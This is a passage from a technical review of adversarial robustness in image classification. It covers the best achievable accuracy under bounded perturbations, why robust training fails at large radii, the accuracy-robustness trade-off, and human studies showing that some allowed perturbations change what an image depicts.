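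With unequal classes, no classifier is best both on unaltered inputs and under attack, which Dobriban and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Equal classes of this shape don't have this trade-off, because the classifier that is best on unaltered inputs is also the best under attack, up to radius 1.

With other class distributions, a constant predictor can become unbeatable at a radius smaller than half the distance between the class means. In one of Frank's examples, both classes lie between −1 and 1. The larger class, with two thirds of the inputs, becomes steadily less dense from left to right, and the smaller one does the reverse. Half the distance between their means is 0.33, but the constant predictor is unbeatable from a radius of 0.22. The best clean accuracy is only 78%, against 67% for the constant predictor, so the attacker has a smaller lead to remove.

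### More than two classes

The arguments about the whole input space and about a single shared input work for any number of classes, but the matching formula can fail when there are three. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) analyses three inputs from three classes, each of which conflicts with the other two. The largest matching has one pair, since a second pair would have to reuse an input, so the formula would allow a classifier to be right about two of the three. But it can be right about only one, because any two of the inputs conflict.

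For any number of classes, the most test inputs a classifier can get right under attack is the size of the largest set of test inputs that contains no conflicting pair. With two classes, a matching algorithm finds that size quickly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, so an exact solution can be infeasible for large test sets. A matching still gives a valid upper limit, though it may be higher than the true maximum.

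Dai and colleagues make the problem easier by letting the classifier choose its label at random. Each test input $v$ then has a probability $q_v$ of being classified correctly under the worst attack. If an attack can turn several inputs with different labels into the same altered input, their $q_v$ can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's label probabilities at that altered input add up to 1. Maximising the average $q_v$ under these limits is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

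Randomness sometimes helps. If any two of the three inputs can be altered into the same input, but all three cannot, the classifier can choose at random between the two possible labels in each overlap and be right half the time on average. If all three can become the same input, the best average is one third, which a constant predictor achieves. With two classes, randomness never raises the best achievable score.

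The number of groups to check grows very fast with the number of classes, so Dai and colleagues also solve the program with only pairs, or only groups of up to three or four. Leaving out the larger groups can only raise the result, so it is still an upper bound on every classifier's score. At small radii, the larger groups made little difference.

With several classes, the best classifier may drop one label long before it drops all but one. Dobriban and colleagues place three bell curves in a row, with means −1, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and look for the best classifier with two boundaries. A middle region narrower than $2\varepsilon$ is useless, because the attacker can push every input out of it, and it also takes some inputs from the outer classes. So the best middle region is either wider than $2\varepsilon$ or absent, and a tiny change in the class shares can switch the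 optimum from one to the other. With outer classes of equal size and no attacker, the middle label disappears if its class is less than 61% as common as each outer class. At radius 0.4 this threshold is at least 98%, so a middle class with 32% of the data gets no label.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives the most general bounds. Earlier work on three or more classes had mostly counted right and wrong labels, whereas developers usually train networks on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The paper derives the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier could reach under attack, along with similar limits for other losses. It also shows that calculating the limits from only small groups of classes at a time gives results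 that are still valid but less strict.

If a single input lies in every perturbation set, a constant predictor also achieves the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy. It does this by always outputting the class shares as its probabilities. With ten equally common classes, its loss is ln 10, about 2.30. Changing the training loss therefore doesn't remove the advantage of ignoring the input.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove central limit theorems for the lowest achievable error, which describe how much its value varies from one random sample to another. They also show that, under a fixed radius, this error can be very sensitive to small changes in the data. In their example, three equally likely points, one from each class, have perturbation sets that share a point, so the lowest achievable error is two thirds. If one of the points moves away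 from the other two by any distance, however small, its perturbation set separates from theirs and the error drops to one third.

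## How large must perturbations be before this happens on real data?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy can rank networks in the reverse order of their clean accuracy once an attacker may change each pixel by 32/255, four times the usual radius. Shaeiri and colleagues published an example in 2020. One of their three networks had the usual training against changes of up to 8/255. The other two started from weights trained in that way and then made five more passes through the training images, with a radius of 16/255 or 32/255. A 200-step attack on each network gave these scores:

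| Final training radius | Clean accuracy | Score at 8/255 | Score at 16/255 | Score at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| Constant predictor | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last column, a network that labels a third of ordinary photographs correctly ranks first, while the network that labels 87% of them correctly ranks last, nine points below a constant predictor.

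Much of this reversal reflects the radius used in training. The networks trained at 16/255 and 32/255 each lead at their own training radius. Shaeiri and colleagues warn against expecting a network to resist larger changes than those it met in training. The last network does resist attack, since it keeps about half of its correct answers under the strongest one, while the first network keeps almost none. But the extra training lowered clean accuracy by 54 points, and the result beats a constant predictor by only six points.

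The table doesn't show whether 32/255 is too large for every classifier or only for these three. To find out, researchers can use the distances between images to calculate the highest adversarial accuracy any classifier could achieve at that size.

### Best achievable scores on real images

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated it for two classes from each of three datasets: threes and sevens from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. They applied the matching calculation to 2,000 training images per class, using Euclidean distance and a range of radii. They also trained networks to resist attacks of the same sizes. On ordinary images, such networks can tell the two classes apart 99.9% of the time for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% of the time for CIFAR-10.

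Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Below those radii, the networks partly resisted attacks but still made more errors than the calculated minimum. Training failed at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10, even though an attacker needs a much larger radius there than on the other two datasets to push the best achievable score down to 50%. A failed training run is therefore poor evidence that the radius is too large for any classifier.

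With a limit on the largest pixel change, the best achievable score for these pairs of classes stays at or near 100% until the radius reaches 0.5, where it drops to 50%. On MNIST, this is because a three and a seven nearly always differ at some pixel that is ink in one and blank in the other. The distance between them is therefore close to 1, and they conflict only when the radius is close to 0.5. The radius of 32/255 in the first table is only about 0.125, so the low scores there probably reflect the limits of training far more than any limit on what a classifier could do, although the calculation covered only two classes.

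Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with more classes and found a wider gap. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships, their trained network had an error rate of about 60% at a Euclidean radius where the lowest achievable error was close to zero. A constant predictor would have an error rate of 67%. Larger networks helped slightly at small radii but not at larger ones.

They also looked up the best certified networks for all ten classes on a public ranking. They calculated that no errors were unavoidable at any radius in the next table.

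| Test set | Euclidean radius | Best achievable score | Best certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 100% | 73% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 100% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 100% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 100% | 20% |

These certified scores date from 2023 or earlier, and a certificate can understate a network's true adversarial accuracy. But loose proofs alone can't easily explain an 80-point gap at radius 2.0, because networks tested with attacks also fell far short.

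For ten classes, Dai and colleagues used the approximation that checks only small groups of conflicting images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 3, they found 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them didn't change the result. They also calculated a score that some classifier is certain to reach. At small radii, this guaranteed score nearly equals the upper limit, so the best achievable score is known almost exactly. From a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed score drops sharply and the best achievable score becomes uncertain.

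These limits apply to any function, including one that memorizes the images used in the calculation, so they don't guarantee that a developer could find a network that does as well on new images.

### Why training fails first

Some of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained collapsed to a single answer because they were too small. The smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second. A much larger one reached over 89% adversarial accuracy at the same radius, 0.3, so conflicts between the images can't explain the collapse.

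Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) that a similar collapse is unavoidable for linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add the results. Beyond some perturbation radius, the best weights under attack are all zero, so the classifier ignores its input.

For two equally common classes, a short calculation gives a radius at which this must have happened. Label the classes $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let $w$ be the list of weights. The margin $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right about $x$. (A constant added to the score makes no difference here, because it cancels between equal classes.) An attacker who may change every pixel by ε can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Now take the average image of each class, find the pixel where the two averages differ most, and call half of that difference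 $\Delta$. The average margin before the attack is at most $\Delta\sum_i|w_i|$, so the average margin after it is at most

$$(\Delta-\varepsilon)\sum_i|w_i|$$

Once the perturbation size ε reaches $\Delta$, the average margin under perturbation is never positive. The usual training loss is convex in the margin, so the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, and no weights achieve a lower average loss than all-zero weights.

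The average images of two classes can be much more alike than any two individual images, one from each class. The average cat and the average horse are both blurry, even if every cat image differs strongly from every horse image at some pixel. A linear classifier's adversarial accuracy can therefore collapse at a perturbation radius where the best achievable accuracy is still 100%.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues found a related problem in them. During the first 2,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, gradients were smaller at larger radii. Gradients determine how far each step moves the weights, so the network stayed close to its random starting point. In narrow networks, every unit in a layer can also get stuck at zero for all training images. The later layers then receive the same input for every image, so the network makes the same prediction for all of them.

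Better training can move the point of failure. In the experiments of Shaeiri and colleagues, MNIST networks that started from random weights made little progress above a radius of about 0.35, whichever of several designs and learning rates they used. Starting from a network already trained at 0.3 solved the problem within five passes:

| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Score at 0.3 | Score at 0.4 |
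|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| Trained at 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Radius raised step by step from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

Testing at a large radius is still useful here, because all three networks have the same clean accuracy and the score at 0.4 separates the two that resist large changes from the one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues trained a small MNIST network that scored about 80% at 0.4 under the most damaging of their attacks, using a fixed radius and a suitable learning rate. Raising the radius gradually during training increased that to about 83%. On CIFAR-10, however, Shaeiri and colleagues tried several schedules for raising the radius from zero, and none gave a good result.

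### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Networks trained to resist attacks usually lose some clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that it may be unavoidable. In their experiments, training against attacks improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

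They then constructed a case where the conflict is certain. Each input has one strong feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and to its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. With 10,000 weak features and means of ±0.03, each is nearly useless alone, but their average has the label's sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can flip the sign of every mean, and then the average has the label's sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

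No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

$$\text{adversarial accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%.

The 19% limit comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features indicate opposite labels. In unaltered data, this is the typical pattern in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong about at most one fifth of those cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. The attacker reverses the weak features on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. These altered inputs are distributed exactly like the 5%, so the classifier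 again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now makes it wrong. It is therefore right about at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. It could be right about some of the remaining 5% only by making more errors on unaltered data, which would lower the total. More training data can't help, because the limit applies to every classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

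Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like this example. The attacker in the example can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class means. In the earlier example with two bell curves, half that distance was enough to make a constant predictor unbeatable. To compare the usual radii with the distances between real classes, Yang and colleagues searched four image collections for the closest pairs with different labels, measuring distance by the largest pixel change. The collections include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of ImageNet's classes.

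| Collection | Radius in their tests | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | First conflict between training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column lists half the distance between the closest training images, which is the radius at which their perturbation sets first overlap. On CIFAR-10 that radius is about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The more common MNIST radius of 0.3 is also too small for any overlap. At 32/255, the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table that opens this section, the perturbation sets of at least one pair of training images overlap.

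Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN images because the figure would not have made sense with them included. One picture appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can get both copies right at any radius, and another picture is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pairs and two very noisy pictures.

If every two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has perfect adversarial accuracy at any radius below $r$. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

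Their experiments suggest that networks trained by those methods learn to resist attacks mostly around images they have already seen. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored about 93% under attack on its training images and 44% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, sometimes improved both clean and adversarial accuracy. For one training method on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and adversarial accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%.

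*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that also work on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns a distribution where no robust and highly accurate classifier exists. They allowed that such a classifier might exist for real images, but expected networks to rely on fragile features anyway. The measurements favour Yang and colleagues' view that the usual radii don't force a conflict between robustness and accuracy on these image collections. Their argument doesn't apply to radii larger than half the distance between classes.

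### What the distances leave open

Altering an image may change its true label even when the test images are widely separated, because the separation is measured only between images in the dataset and an attacker creates new ones.

Suppose the test set holds only two of the ten numbers from the earlier example, −5 from class A and 1 from class B, with the true boundary still at 0. They are 6 apart, so an attacker can't move both to the same point unless the radius is at least 3. But a radius of 2 is enough to move 1 to −1, whose true label is A. At that radius, the accurate classifier has an adversarial accuracy of 50%. A classifier with its boundary at −2 scores 100%, although it misclassifies every number from −2 up to 0.

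An attacker may also turn a photograph of a cat into something that looks like a dog without coming near any dog in the test set, because a collection of 10,000 images contains a tiny fraction of all possible dog images. So even when the best achievable score is 100%, a classifier that labels the altered images correctly might score lower. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that two classes could be closer together in an unlimited supply of images than in any finite sample. People have to look at the altered images to find out when their class really changes.

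### Using large radii to catch faulty tests

The one dependable use of large radii is to expose attacks that don't work. Once the radius is large enough to turn every image solid grey, any accuracy above the largest class's share of the images must come from a faulty test. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues applied this reasoning to a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at radius 0.7 after testing only against the one-step attack.

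Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network on MNIST at radius 0.5. It seemed to score 80% against the attack used in training, although no classifier can exceed 11.35% at that radius on the full test set. An attack with 1,000 smaller steps lowered the score to 30%. Another attack, which took 2,000 steps and used the exact gradient of the loss instead of only its sign, lowered it to between 14% and 20%. Even 14% is above the limit, so the strongest attack still missed some perturbations that would have fooled the network.

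The network had overfitted to the training attack. Its loss had become so jagged around each image that attacks following the slope failed to find changes that would fool it, which researchers call gradient obfuscation. Training with a finer attack removed much of this false robustness. The network then scored 30% against that attack, and even the coarser attack from the original training could fool it. By contrast, the network trained at 0.4 kept its score of 90% against all the stronger attacks. That is also well above 11.35%, but at 0.4 an attacker can't turn a digit with pure black and pure white pixels into solid grey, so the score could be real.

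At radius 0.5, a tester can find an upper limit on a network's adversarial accuracy without running any attack, by showing the network one grey image. The accuracy can't exceed the fraction of test images that belong to the class the network predicts for the grey image.

A constant predictor can mislead a tester who expects an unlimited attack to reduce accuracy to zero. If an MNIST network stays at exactly 11.35% however strong the attack, the attack may be working perfectly on a network that answers "1" every time. Counting the labels the network gives to unaltered test images will usually show whether this is the case.

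## When do allowed changes alter what people see?

At the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, an attacker can change about a fifth of the test digits so that people read them as different digits. At 0.4, an attacker who edits the images by hand can do this to nearly nine digits in ten. The usual CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, is far smaller, but some photographs altered within it no longer show the animal or vehicle that the original label names. A classifier is scored as correct on such an image only if it gives the original label, which people would reject. Researchers have asked people to label altered images to find out how often allowed changes alter what people see.

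### What people saw in altered digits

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed experiment on digits. A program took a random MNIST test digit, say an 8, and compared it with images of other digits. It shifted and rotated those images slightly, which doesn't change what they show, and altered the 8 using the closest one as a guide. The program didn't use a classifier, so it didn't aim the altered digits at any particular network.

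The program altered 100 digits. One member of the team also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The team counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a label and that label differed from the original one.

| Radius (largest pixel change) | Digits changed by the program | Digits changed by hand |
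|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed about the other two. The alterations, rather than careless answers, therefore explain the changed labels.

The jump between the two radii in the last column probably occurs because the larger radius lets an attacker make the old and new strokes closer in brightness. MNIST digits are mostly white strokes (1) on a black background (0). At radius 0.3, an attacker can fade the old strokes to 0.7 and draw new ones at 0.3, which leaves the old strokes more than twice as bright. At radius 0.4, these values become 0.6 and 0.4, so the strokes are much easier to combine into another shape.

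All four percentages are best read as minimums, because at 0.4 the program failed on most of the digits that a person with an image editor could have changed, and a more skilful person might do better at 0.3. Under a different rule, which limits how many pixels change but not by how much, the program succeeded on 55% of digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in those cases.

### How a correct certificate can mislead

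Tramèr and colleagues then tried the altered digits on a certified network. Its developers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it gives the original label under every change within radius 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96 times, but its labels matched people's only 63 times. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the ten digits would.

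The proof is correct, but it doesn't address whether people would still give the altered image its original label. If a change within the radius turns a 3 into a 5, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify the result as a 3.

A network is over-stable if it keeps its answer when an alteration has changed what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. The constant predictor is the extreme case, with a valid certificate at every radius because its answer never changes. The certified network also gives a single answer to every image within 0.4 of a test digit covered by its certificate, but that answer differs between test digits, so its clean accuracy is high. We can detect a constant predictor from its low clean accuracy, but not an over-stable network like this one, because its errors from over-stability occur only on altered images.

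An ideal classifier, one that agreed with people on every image, would be marked wrong on each test digit that an attacker can turn into another digit. If the 50 digits altered by hand are typical, it would score at most 12% at radius 0.4, close to the 11.35% of a predictor that always answers "1". The certified network scores at least 87%, so adversarial accuracy would rank it at least 75 points above the ideal classifier, even though it disagrees with people.

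The same calculation gives a limit of about 79% at the usual radius of 0.3, where the program changed 21% of the digits. Published networks already score well above that. The MNIST network that Melis and colleagues trained for certificates, for example, has a proven score of 93.98%. If 21% of test digits can become other digits, that network must misclassify an altered version of at least 15% of the test set. The 21% estimate comes from only 100 digits and could be off by several points, but not by enough to raise the limit to the network's score.

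### Robust networks agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues also compared ordinary and robust networks on the digits that people labeled differently after the alteration. The next table shows the share of these digits on which each network gave people's new label. All the networks in the table matched people on 99% of unaltered digits.

| Network | Changed within 0.3 | Changed within 0.4 |
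|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues, radius 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS, a published defence | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of ABS | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network ranks first in both columns, although an attacker can fool it with much smaller changes. Binary-ABS had a reported adversarial accuracy of 60% at radius 0.4, and it contradicted people on 92% of the changed digits at that radius. The figures come from only a few dozen digits, so small differences between the robust networks mean little, but the gap between them and the ordinary network is large.

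Every network does worse in the column for the smaller radius because smaller changes are less likely to alter a network's answer, and here the answer should change.

Among networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger radii also agreed with people less often. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, although few people would want a digit's label to change within such a small distance. A network trained at 0.2 was over-stable against changes of 0.3 and more, whereas resistance to ordinary attacks mostly ends at the training radius.

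A network can learn to be wrong in this way and still do well on new test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the collected data but don't define it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8. At radius 0.4, an attacker can't change that number in an image of pure black and white pixels, because white fades only to 0.6 and black rises only to 0.4. But the attacker can still redraw the strokes so that people see another digit.

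They also give a simplified mathematical case. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is worth +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, worth +1 or −1, has the same sign in, say, 95% of the data, because the people who collected it left out unusual inputs. An attacker with a radius of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has about 95% adversarial accuracy at that radius, but when the attacker reverses the first feature, the classifier usually keeps a label that is no longer true. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the feature that attackers couldn't reverse was genuinely related to the label, whereas the second feature here matches the label only because of how people collected the data.

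If the collection causes the problem, more varied training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit, then changed its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often, and high adversarial accuracy at large radii became harder to reach. Both results fit the explanation, since a high score at those radii requires wrong answers. But the networks trained at large radii still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

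### Why distance is a poor guide to meaning

A smaller radius would reduce these errors, but no radius separates the changes that matter to people from those that don't. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in Euclidean distance, yet random noise of the same size is hard to see. A classifier that must keep its answer within a distance of 19 has to label the pineapple a goldfinch, but with a smaller radius it could misclassify the noisy goldfinch. Any collection of photographs with small objects has this problem, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

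A better measure of distance would solve the problem completely only if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With that measure and one labelled example of each class, one could label any new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest example, which would always be from its own class.

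Other researchers have found that perturbations can change the meaning of colour photographs at radii used in tests. Tramèr and colleagues cite three examples. Co and colleagues used a pattern of size 16/255 to make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain (ImageNet has a class for shower curtains). On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled people with changes of 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues could blend one class into another with changes of 32/255.

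Shaeiri and colleagues also used that last radius as the largest in their CIFAR-10 experiments. A classifier could in principle score far higher there than their networks did, but some of the gain would come from keeping labels that no longer fit the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that networks trained at this radius are already over-stable.

### Invalid photographs at the usual radius

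An invalid perturbation is an allowed change that makes the original label no longer fit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for such changes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They had first asked whether larger networks and more training images could ever bring adversarial accuracy close to 100%.

They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million adjustable numbers, on up to 100 million artificial images produced by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

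$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the size of the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, so $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Converted to adversarial accuracy, it corresponds to a limit of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

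A formula fitted to existing networks might be wrong about networks so much larger, so Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the images could explain the limit. Their best network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy, the highest at the time. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, labelled those 2,629 altered images. The people also rated their confidence in each answer as high or low, and afterwards they labelled the unaltered versions.

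The four labellers did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, and each did at least 21% worse. The team counted an altered image as valid if two labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

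To estimate people's accuracy on the whole test set, the team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 altered images that the network labelled correctly. This gives an average accuracy of 90.46%, very close to the limit from the formula. GPT-4 would reach 85.31% on the same assumption.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
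| People, estimated average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score by almost six points but leaves 1,902 errors on images that people could usually recognize. So 72% of the network's lost points were for real mistakes. At this radius, adversarial accuracy still mostly measures what researchers want it to.

The human estimate is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. All three people belonged to the research team, and three is a small group when people can disagree about what a 32 by 32 pixel image shows. The 727 may also include photographs that were hard to recognize before they were altered, because the validity test used only the altered versions.

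A more basic problem is that the attack was designed to fool the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, their figures don't show how people would perform against an attack designed to fool people. An attacker who could search for the images most confusing to a person might push human accuracy well below 90%. The study also didn't examine the 7,371 altered images on which the network kept the original label. If the network is over-stable, some of those images could be invalid too, and they would count as successes for the network and, by assumption, for people. Both problems would make the estimate for people too high.

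The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but it may be partly a coincidence, because one is extrapolated from networks that each faced an attack designed for them, while the other describes people who faced an attack designed for something else.

The invalid images confirm that the best achievable score isn't a realistic target. A score of 100% is possible in principle at 8/255, but to reach it a classifier would have to give the original label even to altered images in which people clearly see something else. These invalid images make up almost 3% of the test set in this study (39% of 727 images). People have no firm answer for the ambiguous images, so a classifier can't contradict them there.

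### The record in 2026

The public CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has moved little since that experiment. In May 2026, the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, at 73.71%, and a network using a method called MeanSparse second, at 73.10%. Bunzel's July 2026 survey lists the MeanSparse network first, at 75.28%. The difference may be because the survey uses AutoAttack scores, while RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

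By either figure, the record is 15 to 17 points below the estimate for people. The best network from 2020 in the same table scored 65.87%, so the record rose about eight points in four years and then stopped rising. None of the 98 networks in Bunzel's survey is more recent than 2024.

If progress resumes, the score will become harder to interpret as it nears 90%. Invalid images account for 28% of the best network's errors now, and that share would grow as developers removed the real mistakes. A network that scored well above 90% might have better judgement than the three labellers or might be over-stable, and readers couldn't tell which from the score alone. MNIST scores at radius 0.3 have already passed this point.

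### Evidence from other images and from text

The problem also occurs with larger photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that changes that are small in Euclidean distance can mislead people on ImageNet photographs. People were easier to mislead when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks. In an earlier experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the attacked networks had no such training, and the altered images misled people only when they had very little time to look.

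Invalid images are a larger concern for robust networks than for ordinary ones. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with changes that mean nothing to people, but fooling a robust one within the same radius more often requires changing what the picture appears to show.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two examples from CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Fort had helped develop a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and at several image resolutions. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that an attack had altered within 8/255 and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network did. Two images chosen by a developer of the defence can't show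 how common such cases are, and a short list makes it easier to pick the attacker's label than an open question would.

The same note describes a case in which the radius grew by accident. Another team had reported an attack that brought the defence's adversarial accuracy close to zero. Fort found that each of the attack's 20 rounds started from the image altered in the round before, so a limit of 8/255 per round could add up to 160/255, or about 0.63. A change that large can turn any photograph solid grey, so the near-zero result did not measure the quality of the defence.

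The team acknowledged the error and repeated the test with the correct limit. The new version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack reduced the defence's adversarial accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Testing at the correct limit was necessary to establish that the defence was much weaker than its developers had thought.

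In text, a very small edit can change the true label. Deleting "not" from "this film is not worth seeing" reverses the opinion. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as they could. A rule that lets an attacker alter a fixed number of words would permit many of those edits. A classifier that kept its original answer after such an edit would be over-stable, like the certified digit network.

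## Does it help to count only changes that keep the true label?

Counting only changes that keep the true label helps in the ten-number example. At radius 5.5, the accurate classifier's adversarial accuracy is 0%. When each altered input is judged by its own true label instead, the accurate classifier scores 100%, and the fragile, reversed and constant classifiers all score 0%. Testers can't compute this score for photographs, because no program can give the true label of every possible image. Researchers have proposed substitutes, some based on distances between test inputs and others on people's judgements.

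A simpler remedy would be to keep the radius so small that no allowed change alters the true label.

### Why some researchers want to test large changes

Real attackers rarely limit themselves to small changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed off a television. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

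These attackers face different limits. The streamer has to preserve one particular video, while the spammer can send anything that carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything. Yet Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker starts from a random test input and can move it only up to a maximum distance.

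Distance is a poor guide to what people see, so raising the maximum distance doesn't make the test realistic. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by the usual distance measures. A test based on Gilmer and colleagues' examples would cover changes that leave the content alone, even if they are large in distance, rather than every change within a large radius.

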